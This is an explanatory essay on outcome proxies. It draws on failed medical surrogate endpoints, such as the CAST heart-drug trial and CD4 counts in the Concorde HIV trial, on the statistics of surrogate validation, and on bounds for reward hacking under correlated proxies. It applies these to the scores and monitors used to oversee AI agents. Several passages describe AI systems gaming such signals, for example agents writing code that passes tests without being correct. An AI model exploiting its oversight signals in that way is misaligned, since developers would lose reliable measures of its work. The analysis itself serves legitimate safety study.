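# When a proxy proven in one setting can be used to supervise AI agents in another

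## Outcome proxies, and the heart drugs that showed how they mislead

An outcome proxy is a measurement used in place of a result, called the true outcome, that is slow, costly or impossible to observe. Doctors use blood pressure as a proxy for future strokes, and software companies use automated scores as a proxy for the quality of an AI model's work. Both also take proxies that were checked in one setting and use them in others where nobody has checked them, which only sometimes works. In medicine, where proxies are called surrogate endpoints, the standard cautionary example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987 and was sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Within two years, the trial had shown that two widely used heart drugs were killing patients even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats they were prescribed to treat.

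### Why doctors prescribed the drugs

A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and its electrical system. Many survivors then have extra heartbeats, in which a lower chamber contracts before it has finished filling.

These beats predicted death. In a study that monitored 1,739 male heart-attack survivors for an hour each and then followed them for two years on average, men with runs or other complex patterns of extra beats had three times the risk of sudden coronary death. In *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, the 26% of patients with ten or more extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as the rest. That link held after adjustment for other risk factors, such as a weakly pumping heart. According to the same paper, drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias.

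*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) quotes the usual account of the mechanism, which was also plausible. An extra beat can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon ends in sudden death unless someone shocks the heart back into rhythm. So the extra beats predicted death, they had a known way of causing it, and drugs could remove them. Mike Lauer, a deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalled in *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this reasoning. Many of them thought a trial would be unethical because it would deny half the patients a treatment that, in their view, obviously worked.

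*Relationship between clinical features of acute myocardial infarction and ventricular runs* (1981) attributed the higher death rate among patients prone to runs of extra beats to the severity of their heart disease, not to the runs. If so, a badly damaged heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths, and suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. The two papers disagree about whether the beats carried a risk of their own. Even if they did, a drug that suppressed them would not necessarily remove the risk, because it might have other effects.

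Leefmann, relying on a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman, describes a conference that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies organised together to settle whether approval trials should count deaths or only suppressed beats. (Leefmann accepts Holman's account for the sake of argument, without checking it independently.) Industry-friendly speakers dominated the conference, and the panel chose suppressed beats, which were cheaper to study. The FDA agreed, although several of its own members acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a therapeutic benefit. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that the FDA had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors were also giving the drugs to people with benign extra beats, and the manufacturers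 estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other in April 1989.

### What the trial did and found

CAST recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. It excluded, among others, anyone whose irregular rhythm had caused fainting, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

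Before assigning anyone to a group, the investigators gave every patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine and adjusted the treatment to try to suppress the extra beats, which they measured with a portable heart recorder. According to their *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people entered this phase and the drugs worked in 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only those 1,727 were then randomly assigned either to continue on a drug that had suppressed their extra beats or to switch to a placebo. The proxy had therefore already improved in everyone in the drug group, so if suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in these patients.

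In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the interim figures. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Their full count, after an average of ten months of follow-up, was as follows.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
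| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

In the drug group, 8.3% of patients died, compared with 3.5% in the placebo group. The excess was largest for deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The drug group also had more deaths from other cardiac causes, mostly from shock after a new heart attack or from chronic heart failure, which the theory about extra beats did not cover.

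Only counting deaths would have revealed the problem. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, new non-fatal heart attacks, heart failure, and dangerous but survivable rhythms. A doctor monitoring a patient on flecainide would have seen fewer abnormal beats on the heart recording and no more warning signs than usual.

The investigators could not say why the drugs killed. Lane and Tinker (2017) set out one proposal in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*. An electrical wave can travel in a loop around damaged tissue and keep re-exciting it, provided the tissue ahead has recovered when the wave returns. Encainide and flecainide slow the wave, which gives the tissue more time to recover and makes a fatal loop easier to sustain. This is still a hypothesis, but it shows how a drug could suppress the isolated extra beats while making the lethal rhythm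 more likely.

The result was not limited to the first two drugs. The investigators continued with moricizine alone, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the entry rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. Lane and Tinker report that the outcome was similar. They also describe a later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on a different set of channels in heart cells. That trial ended early, with 5.0% of the treated patients dead compared with 3.1% on placebo.

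### Predicting an outcome and responding as it does

The extra-beat count could be used to predict which heart-attack survivors were more likely to die, but not to determine whether a drug had made a patient less likely to die. For that, the proxy has to respond to treatment as the true outcome does, so that a treatment that improves one improves the other. Researchers can establish that a measurement predicts an outcome just by observing patients, but to establish that it responds to treatment in the right way, they have to intervene and then measure both the proxy and the outcome, usually in more than one trial.

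*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on proxies in cancer trials, observes that a candidate proxy usually predicts the outcome when researchers compare patients with one another, but less often when they compare the effects of treatments. It offers two explanations that fit the heart drugs well. Some background factor may affect both the proxy and the outcome, or the treatment may affect the outcome in a way that doesn't involve the proxy.

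CAST also showed how everyday clinical experience could mislead doctors. Researchers compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths, partly because their hearts were healthier to begin with, though some of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Doctors in a 1985 clinic with no placebo group would have seen that patients who responded to the drug outlived those who did not. They would naturally have credited the drug, and acting on that mistake would have killed patients.

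A treatment can also help patients in ways the proxy doesn't capture. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, helped heart-attack survivors live longer, and Maloney notes that the benefit seemed unrelated to suppressing extra beats. *Surrogate endpoints* describes a treatment for chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, that protected patients against serious infections without changing the laboratory markers researchers had expected to explain its effect. A regulator who required a change in the proxy would have rejected both treatments.

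A proxy much closer to the lethal event than a count of stray beats also failed. *Preventing sudden death in coronary cardiomyopathy* (Pavia and Wilkoff, 2001) describes a trial in which doctors used electrical pulses to try to provoke a dangerous rhythm in each patient's heart, and changed the drug until they no longer could. The drugs chosen this way gave no survival benefit. Implanted defibrillators, which stop a dangerous rhythm after it starts, cut total deaths by more than half, although the trial did not randomly assign patients to drugs or devices.

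Even the true outcome must be chosen with care, because a count of deaths from one cause is itself a proxy if the question is whether patients live longer. Pavia and Wilkoff also summarise a European trial of amiodarone, another rhythm drug, in which deaths from arrhythmia fell by 35% but total deaths did not change.

### Why people use proxies anyway

Researchers still need proxies. Sometimes the true outcome is rare. In one large trial of older people with high blood pressure, strokes and coronary events ran at 2.71 per hundred people per year on placebo and 1.87 on treatment, so doctors had to treat about 120 people for a year to prevent one event. A trial that counts such events needs thousands of participants, while one that measures blood pressure needs far fewer. Sometimes the outcome comes late, or there are too few patients. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*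 (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) discusses inherited diseases that mostly affect fewer than one person in 10,000, where a conventional survival trial may never be possible. Researchers judge anthrax vaccines by the antibodies in volunteers' blood because it would be unethical to expose the volunteers to anthrax. Lauer, though sceptical, points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol do also prevent strokes and heart attacks.

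People who supervise AI agents face the same shortages. An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, running programs, editing files or sending messages. A fault in code an agent wrote may surface months later. Deliberate sabotage, if it happens, may be very rare. Reading a long proof or research report properly takes an expert a day. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes what it is telling a user.

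So developers rely on oversight signals, which are scores or alarms that they use to reward, monitor or approve an AI system. A signal used as a training reward makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A monitor flags or blocks suspicious actions while the agent works. A release gate helps people decide whether to deploy a model or accept a piece of its work.

Several kinds of instrument produce these signals. A verifier is a program or model that checks an answer against a reference, such as the known solution to a math problem. Developers train a reward model on human preferences so that it can score new responses. An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs, often against written criteria.

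The extra-beat count was used for at least two of these jobs. Doctors adjusted each patient's treatment until the count fell, much as training adjusts a model until its reward rises. The FDA also used a fall in the count as a criterion for approving drugs.

### What can change when a signal moves

People easily confuse signal transfer with skill transfer. A company transfers a signal when it uses a reward model built for chat answers to score legal memos. If it instead trains a model on mathematics and finds that the model's legal memos improve, a skill has transferred, and the company still needs a trustworthy way to score the memos.

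In signal transfer, the source setting is where someone validated the proxy, and the target setting is where someone now wants to use it. The most obvious way the two can differ is in their populations. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's warning from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence about them. The warning may be right for some of those patients, but CAST's results can't establish that. The same doubt applies when a company adopts a quality score that was checked on another company's customers.

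The kind of intervention can also change while the population stays the same. This is what went wrong with the heart drugs. Doctors had learned what extra beats meant in survivors generally, then used the count to judge patients whose beats a particular drug had suppressed. *Surrogate endpoints* notes that a proxy suited to one class of treatment may not suit another that works by a different mechanism. For an AI product, the equivalent might be using a score that tracked user satisfaction across small changes of wording to judge a model trained by a new method.

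Environments change too. Lane and Tinker note that only 20 to 30% of CAST's patients were taking beta blockers, which is low by later standards, so even a sound measurement from 1989 describes patients receiving the background care of that time. Agents likewise encounter new tools, codebases and users after someone has validated the signal.

Using a proxy to supervise AI agents also changes who produces the work, which has no close counterpart in medicine. Programmers write software tests with human mistakes in mind. An agent may make different mistakes, so a test that caught nearly every bug in human code could miss many of the agent's.

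Finally, the proxy can be optimised harder in the new setting. Doctors in CAST could try three drugs, each at a few doses, and they stopped when the recording showed few abnormal heartbeats. A training run can score millions of attempts and shift the model towards whatever scored highest, including any behaviour that raises the score without improving the work.

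## What must be true for a proxy to carry over

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a formal requirement for proxies. A measurement should be called a surrogate only if it gives a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true outcome at all. This means a treatment should change the proxy if, and only if, it also changes the outcome.

### Prentice's conditions

Write $T$ for the treatment a patient gets, $S$ for the proxy and $Y$ for the true outcome. Researchers usually turn the definition into four conditions:

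- The treatment changes the proxy: $P(S \mid T) \neq P(S)$.
- The treatment changes the outcome: $P(Y \mid T) \neq P(Y)$.
- The proxy predicts the outcome: $P(Y \mid S) \neq P(Y)$.
- Among patients with the same proxy value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: $P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$.

The last condition, the demanding one, is that a heart patient with two extra beats an hour must have the same outlook whether a drug suppressed the others or the patient never had them. CAST showed otherwise, because the drug group had fewer extra beats but more deaths. For AI agents, the condition is that two programs with the same test score must be equally good, whichever model wrote them.

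Prentice's criteria are hard to check because a trial can show that a difference exists but cannot prove that the difference is exactly zero. Checking them also requires a trial that measured the outcome and found that the treatment affected it, and by then the proxy is no longer needed for that treatment. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the operational conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for binary endpoints, such as alive or dead. A 2024 guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, rates Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

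A proxy can also appear to meet the last condition while missing part of what the drug does. Suppose that severe disease worsens both the proxy and the outcome. Among patients with the same good reading, the treated ones will tend to have more severe disease, because they needed the drug to reach that reading. If the drug also helps in a way the proxy doesn't capture, the extra benefit and the extra sickness can cancel out, and the condition then appears to hold. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes more generally that the criteria leave out common causes of proxy and outcome, and that comparing patients who happen to have the same proxy value is not the same as setting that value by experiment.

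A less strict version of the test measures the share of the treatment's effect that disappears after adjusting for the proxy. If a drug improves the outcome by 4 points overall, but by only 1 point among patients with equal proxy values, the share is 75%. Common causes of the proxy and the outcome can bias this number too, as Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau (2025) warn in *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis*.

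### Comparing effects across trials

All of this concerns one treatment in one trial, but people want proxies for treatments whose effect on the outcome nobody has measured yet. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) extends Prentice's approach by replacing its pass-or-fail result with two numbers. One is the strength of the link between proxy and outcome among patients on the same treatment. The other is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the proxy. One trial gives only one such ratio, so a researcher who applies it to a new drug has to assume the ratio stays the same, and only more trials can test that assumption.

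The method that grew out of this work pools many trials. Le Coent and colleagues describe it as measuring association at two levels. Individual-level association is the link between proxy and outcome across individual patients. Trial-level association is the link, across trials, between the treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the outcome. A strong association at one level does not imply a strong association at the other.

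Six invented trials of similar drugs show how the trial-level calculation works. Each effect is the difference between the treated and untreated groups, and higher is better for both measures.

| Trial | Effect on proxy | Effect on true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 2.5 |
| D | 8 | 3.5 |
| E | 10 | 3 |
| F | 12 | 5.5 |

The best straight line through these points is: effect on outcome = −1 + 0.5 × effect on proxy. Trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. Here the squared differences from the average outcome effect add up to 20.5 and the squared misses from the line to 3, so R-squared is 1 − 3/20.5, or 0.85. (Real analyses usually give larger trials more weight, as *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* notes.)

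*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* reports two objections to relying on R-squared. The first is that nobody knows what value is high enough, since a perfect 1 never occurs in practice. The second is that when R-squared is below 1, the prediction for a new trial stays uncertain however many patients that trial enrols, whereas a researcher who measures the outcome directly can reduce the error as far as the budget allows.

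Burzykowski and Buyse therefore proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a real benefit at a given confidence level. For the six trials, the threshold at 95% confidence is about 7.2. A new drug with that effect on the proxy has a predicted benefit of 2.6, and the low end of the plausible range is just above zero. A drug that raises the proxy by 4 has a predicted benefit of 1, but the plausible range runs from −1.7 to 3.7, so the drug could easily be harmful. Even an unlimited number of trials with the same scatter would lower the threshold only to about 5.4.

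A seventh drug in this example, G, works by a different mechanism. It raises the proxy by 10, well above the threshold. The regression line predicts a benefit of 4, with a range of 1.3 to 6.7, but the drug makes the outcome worse by 3. Including trial G in the regression cuts R-squared from 0.85 to 0.12. Nobody could have predicted this from the first six trials. Relying on the threshold therefore depends on judging correctly that the new treatment belongs to the same intervention class as the old ones, and that judgement has to come from outside the regression.

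Trial-level evidence is still the best kind available. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a ranking widely accepted by the bodies that assess which treatments are worth paying for. Trial-level association from randomised trials comes first, followed by individual-level association and then biological plausibility.

### How a better proxy can go with a worse outcome

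Drug G could have harmed patients in a way that bypassed the proxy. Suppose each one-unit rise in the proxy does improve a patient's outcome by 0.5, so that a rise of 10 improves it by 5. If the drug also worsens the outcome by 8 through some other path, the patient ends up 3 worse off. Within each group, patients with a higher proxy value would still do better than those with a lower one.

*Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox and defined it as a case in which a treatment improves the proxy and the proxy improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Knowing the direction of the first two effects is therefore not enough to predict the third. Later writers also use the name when the proxy is merely associated with better outcomes. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele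 for judging the risk of the paradox: whether the treatment might harm patients directly, as drug G does; whether the link between proxy and outcome might come from confounding; and whether the treatment might change the proxy in different people from those in whom the proxy matters.

Confounding can make a proxy misleading even when the treatment has no side effects. Suppose mild disease raises both the proxy and survival, so that survival is 0.5 points higher in patients whose proxy is one unit higher. But raising the proxy in a given patient lowers survival by 0.1 points per unit. A drug that raises the proxy by 10 units then lowers survival by 1 point.

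VanderWeele's third question is less intuitive, because the paradox can arise even when the drug raises the proxy on average, the proxy improves health on average, and the drug acts only through the proxy. For example, a drug might be given to two equal groups of patients. In one, the drug raises the proxy by 30, but the proxy has no effect on health. In the other, each unit of the proxy improves health by 1, but the drug lowers the proxy by 10. On average, the drug raises the proxy by 10 and each unit improves health by 0.5, so a researcher working with averages would expect a benefit of 5. But the first group gains nothing and the second loses 10, for an average loss of 5. Similarly, a change to a coding agent could raise test scores on throwaway scripts and lower them on the payment system.

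If each patient's outcome rises in a straight line with the proxy, all three problems fit in one formula:

$$\text{average change in outcome} = \bar{D} + \bar{\beta} \times \overline{\Delta S} + \mathrm{Cov}(\beta, \Delta S)$$

Here $D$ is the treatment's direct effect on a patient, $\Delta S$ is the change it causes in the proxy, and $\beta$ is how much one unit of the proxy changes that patient's outcome. A bar means the average over patients. The total is −8 + 5 + 0 = −3 for Drug G and 0 + 5 − 10 = −5 for the two-group drug. Because of confounding, a researcher who only observes patients will misestimate $\bar{\beta}$.

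Jiang, Ding and Geng (2015), in *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials*, review several stricter definitions of a surrogate and note that the paradox can occur under every one, even one that requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the proxy. The two-group drug has no direct effect on the outcome, yet it still produces the paradox. Jiang and colleagues add that pooling trials doesn't rule it out either.

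One set of conditions that rules it out has three parts. First, for any proxy level, the share of patients above it must be at least as large in the treated group as in the untreated group. Second, among untreated patients, the average outcome must never get worse as the proxy rises. Third, at every proxy value, treated patients must do at least as well on average as untreated ones. Under the first two conditions, shifting the untreated group's proxy values to match the treated group's can't worsen its average outcome. Under the third, then replacing those outcomes with treated patients' average outcomes at the same proxy values can't worsen the average either. Drug G fails the third condition because its patients do 8 points worse at every proxy value.

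### Moving a proxy to another trial or population

Researchers can check all of these conditions in a trial that measured both the proxy and the outcome, but the next trial will measure only the proxy. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives two examples of drug approvals based on a proxy. US regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and later results showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. They approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

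Hsiao and colleagues point out that conditions that hold in an earlier trial protect patients in a later one only if the average outcome at each proxy value, with and without treatment, is exactly the same in both trials. They think that is unlikely in reality. So a proxy can be perfectly valid in one trial and mislead in the next. Suppose an earlier drug works entirely through the proxy, each unit increase in the proxy improves the outcome by 0.5, and researchers confirm this without error. If they then use the proxy to test drug G, which raises it by 10, their data will look just like data from a harmless drug that raises it by the same amount.

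The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which covers when a causal finding from one setting can be applied in another. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what, marks everywhere the two settings differ, and checks whether experiments in the source setting plus observations in the target setting are enough to calculate the effect in the target.

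Often they are, if only the mix of patients differs. Suppose a unit of the proxy is worth 0.8 to younger patients and 0.2 to older ones. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average is 0.5, and a 10-unit rise is worth 5. In a clinic where 90% of patients are older, the average is 0.26, and the same rise is worth 2.6. Anyone who knows the patients' ages can make the correction by weighting each group by its share in the target:

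$$\text{effect in target} = \sum_x (\text{effect in group } x) \times (\text{share of group } x \text{ in target})$$

This only works if someone recorded the characteristic that matters, the source trial included every group found in the target, and the relationship within each group stays the same. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) requires that within each group $x$, the outcome not depend on the treatment once the proxy is fixed, which is Prentice's last condition. The distribution of the proxy given the treatment, $p(S \mid x, T)$, and that of the outcome given the proxy, $p(Y \mid x, S)$, must also be the same in both settings. The paper gives two cases that break these assumptions. In one, the treatment affects the outcome directly, and in the other, the proxy merely reflects an unobserved variable through which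 the treatment works.

A software company might have validated a quality score mostly on small bug fixes and now want to use it on large rewrites. If it tested enough rewrites, it can reweight the validation results by type of task. But if a new model has learned to write code that passes tests without being correct, the meaning of a given score has changed within every type of task, and reweighting can't fix that.

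Statisticians have recently looked for ways to use a proxy in a new setting while acknowledging that it may not carry over perfectly. The least ambitious approach allows only the mix of patients to change. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also address the problem that nobody ever sees the same patient both treated and untreated. They consider a range of ways those two results might be related and score the proxy by the worst case. The score shrinks towards zero when the data can't rule out that the proxy misleads. In their example, the proxy is the change in kidney function over 18 months and the outcome is the change over two years, which are much more closely related than heartbeats and deaths.

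*A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap* (Gilbert, Peng and colleagues, 2024) accounts for more ways a proxy can fail. Its example is vaccines against Group B Streptococcus, a bacterium that causes invasive disease in about one to three of every 1,000 newborns, so a trial of ordinary size would have fewer than ten cases. Researchers therefore learn from unvaccinated families how antibody levels relate to disease, then measure only antibodies in the vaccine trial. The analyst adds one allowance for effects of the vaccine that antibodies don't capture and another for differences in risk between the two studies. The vaccine succeeds only if, after these allowances, the low end of its estimated benefit is above a minimum agreed with regulators. This is an honest approach, but the analyst has to judge how large the allowances should be.

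Hsiao and colleagues instead ask how different the new trial would have to be for the treatment to cause harm. They generate hundreds of curves relating proxy to outcome, scattered around the one from the earlier trial, and calculate the share that predict harm from the new treatment. They call this share the resilience probability, though a low value is reassuring. They tried the method on two HIV trials, with a count of immune cells as the proxy and the amount of virus in the blood as the outcome, and got 1.4%. That figure depends on how much they let the curves vary. When they allowed much more variation, the calculation indicated a higher risk, and a single earlier trial cannot show how much variation is right.

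Researchers with several earlier trials can estimate the spread from how much the curves differed across them. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) does this for schizophrenia treatments. But this method depends on the new trial coming from the same family as the old ones, so it would fail for Drug G just as the regression did.

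### When training selects for the proxy

Because training favours whatever scores highest on the proxy, a rise in the proxy may overstate the true improvement. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) work out how much true improvement a developer can still count on.

A correlated proxy is a reward that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and for a language model the base policy could be the model before the latest round of training. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to manage traffic, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. With human-like driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars on speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved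 fast while everyone else waited. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

To derive their bound, first standardise both rewards under the base policy, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Call the results $\tilde{Z}$ for the proxy and $Z$ for the true reward. Then split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder $W$:

$$\tilde{Z} = rZ + W$$

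Under the base policy, $W$ has an average of zero, a variance of $1 - r^2$ and no correlation with $Z$. Now take averages over the behaviour of the newly trained policy. The average of $\tilde{Z}$ is the proxy gain, $G$, and the average of $Z$ is the true gain, both in standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{G - (\text{average of } W \text{ under the new policy})}{r}$$

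The danger is that the new policy gets its score from $W$. To see how much it can get, let $w$ be how often the new policy produces a given action in a given situation, divided by how often the base policy does. The average of $W$ under the new policy equals the average of $wW$ under the base policy. Since $W$ averages zero there, it also equals the average of $(w-1)W$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the square root of the average of $(w-1)^2$ times the square root of the average of $W^2$. The average of $(w-1)^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. The average of $W^2$ is $1 - r^2$. So:

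$$\text{true gain} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 at a divergence of 1. At a divergence of 4, it is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed. A policy that keeps half of the base policy's behaviour, doubles its frequency and drops the rest has a divergence of exactly 1. One that keeps only a fifth has a divergence of 4, which isn't a lot of selection by the standards of AI training.

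*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a sharper bound, $rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$. It is sharper because raising the proxy itself uses up some of the divergence, which leaves less room for exploiting $W$. The table compares the two bounds for the same correlation and proxy gain.

| Chi-squared divergence | Share of base behaviour kept | Original bound | Sharper bound |
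|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1/5 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 9 | 1/10 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, $G^2/(1-r^2)$, which is about 2.8 here. Below that divergence, the sharper bound guarantees more.

In this model, a correlation across single actions can be enough for a guarantee because a given action in a given situation always has the same true reward, and training changes only how often the action occurs. A correlation across single patients was not enough for the heart drugs because a drug can change how patients with a given proxy value fare. The model does not cover changes that alter the true reward of the same recorded action, such as deploying the agent among different users.

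The bound describes the worst case, so the true reward may still rise when the bound is negative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward but the bound never exceeds zero, so a developer may never get a positive bound. The bound also covers only behaviour that the base policy sometimes produces. If the new policy does something the base policy never did, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

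When an agent works in many steps, the developer has to limit its divergence from the base policy both in individual choices and in the situations it reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting the difference between individual choices gives no general guarantee. In a simulation of diabetes care, they describe a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy did, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

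Penalising divergence helped in their experiments. In a test with a language model, they used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the "true" reward, though the larger one was also a proxy. Training without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. However, they chose that penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer who needs a proxy often can't do.

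The same difficulty applies to $r$. Estimating it requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. A correlation of 0.8 measured on chat answers is not an estimate of the correlation on legal memos. Any estimate also goes out of date when the developer starts the next round of training from a model that behaves differently.

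## CD4 counts in HIV: the same rise from different drugs

CD4 cells are white blood cells that coordinate the body's response to infection. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, infects and destroys them. A healthy adult has roughly 500 to 1,500 in each microlitre of blood. As the count falls over several years, patients start to get opportunistic diseases, which a working immune system would keep in check.

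Low CD4 counts predict illness well. According to *Clinical prognostic value of RNA viral load and CD4 cell counts*, a review of untreated infection, by the sixth year of infection people whose counts were lower than those of about three quarters of patients had 6.3 times the risk of AIDS and 5.5 times the risk of death compared with people with typical counts. The mechanism was also clear, so the case for judging drugs by CD4 counts looked at least as good as the case for suppressing extra heartbeats.

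### Concorde

Zidovudine (AZT) was the first antiretroviral, a drug that stops HIV from multiplying. In its first placebo-controlled trial, which lasted 24 weeks, 1 of 145 AIDS patients on the drug died, compared with 19 of 137 on placebo (Geffen and Low, 2017, *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*). Doctors hoped that starting treatment earlier would do even more good.

*Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) tested that hope on 1,749 people in the UK, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. The investigators randomly assigned 877 to start zidovudine at once. The other 872 took a placebo and switched to zidovudine if they fell ill or, under a later amendment, if their CD4 counts stayed low. After three months, the median CD4 count had risen by 20 cells per microlitre in the first group and fallen by 9 in the second. A gap of about 30 cells lasted three years.

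The early treatment did not help patients live longer. In the immediate group, 96 people died, compared with 76 in the deferred group, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost the same number in each group developed AIDS or died (176 and 171).

If the investigators had relied on the CD4 count, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Patients on immediate treatment took significantly longer to fall to half their starting count or to fixed levels such as 200 cells. The committee warned that a trial designed around such measures might have stopped early with a false positive. A European and Australian trial of zidovudine had used a fall below 350 cells as one of its measures. When the Concorde investigators added that measure to illness and death in their own data, immediate treatment looked much better.

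The count may also have influenced the diagnoses. Immediate treatment seemed to delay mild HIV-related illness during the first year, but the committee suspected that doctors diagnosed such illness more readily in patients with low counts. Doctors also used the count to decide when to start preventive treatment against a dangerous form of pneumonia, so patients on early zidovudine started it later. Any proxy that people use to ration other protections carries this risk, including an AI agent's automated score if a developer cuts back human review when the score rises.

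The committee could not explain why the extra cells had not helped, but suggested that zidovudine might move poorly functioning cells into the blood, or that the rise was too small and short-lived to matter. Geffen and Low emphasise that HIV soon evolves resistance to a single drug, so by the time patients in the immediate group fell ill, zidovudine was less likely to work for them. Survival in that group was significantly worse after longer follow-up, although the difference disappeared when researchers pooled the data with those from a similar trial.

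Like Concorde, a US trial of two antiretrovirals gave reason to doubt CD4 counts as a proxy for survival. Treatment Action Group's *Vexed virologists* reports that the count rose by an average of 8.6 cells in one group and fell by 5.9 in the other. After a year, 65.4% of the group whose count rose were alive, compared with 71.2% of the group whose count fell.

### Why regulators still accepted the count

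Hughes, Daniels and colleagues (1998), in *CD4 cell count as a surrogate endpoint in HIV clinical trials*, pooled 15 trials containing 24 comparisons between treatments. The change in CD4 count after six months accounted for only 16% of the treatments' effect on AIDS or death, and 10% of their effect on death alone. But treatments that raised the count more also tended to prevent more illness. If one treatment beat another by 30 to 40 cells or more, it very probably also delayed AIDS or death. Concorde's gap was at the bottom of that range, so its result is a fairly mild failure of the proxy.

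Both findings can be true. If antiretrovirals help mainly by suppressing the virus, and the CD4 count rises as a by-product, the count can be used to rank antiretrovirals fairly well even though its rise explains little of how they work. The count would then be useless for ranking drugs that raise it in some other way.

By then, regulators had a second proxy, viral load, which is the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. It directly measures what antiretrovirals are supposed to reduce. According to aidsmap's *CD4 cell count and viral load accurately predict risk of disease progression*, from 1997 a company could show that a drug lowered viral load and raised CD4 counts, instead of showing that it prevented AIDS and deaths. Trials of one or two antiretrovirals had linked such changes to clinical benefit. Companies won approval for several drugs based on these two measurements, including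 efavirenz and lopinavir. A later analysis that included these drugs found that the measurements predicted a patient's risk of progression whichever antiretroviral they took.

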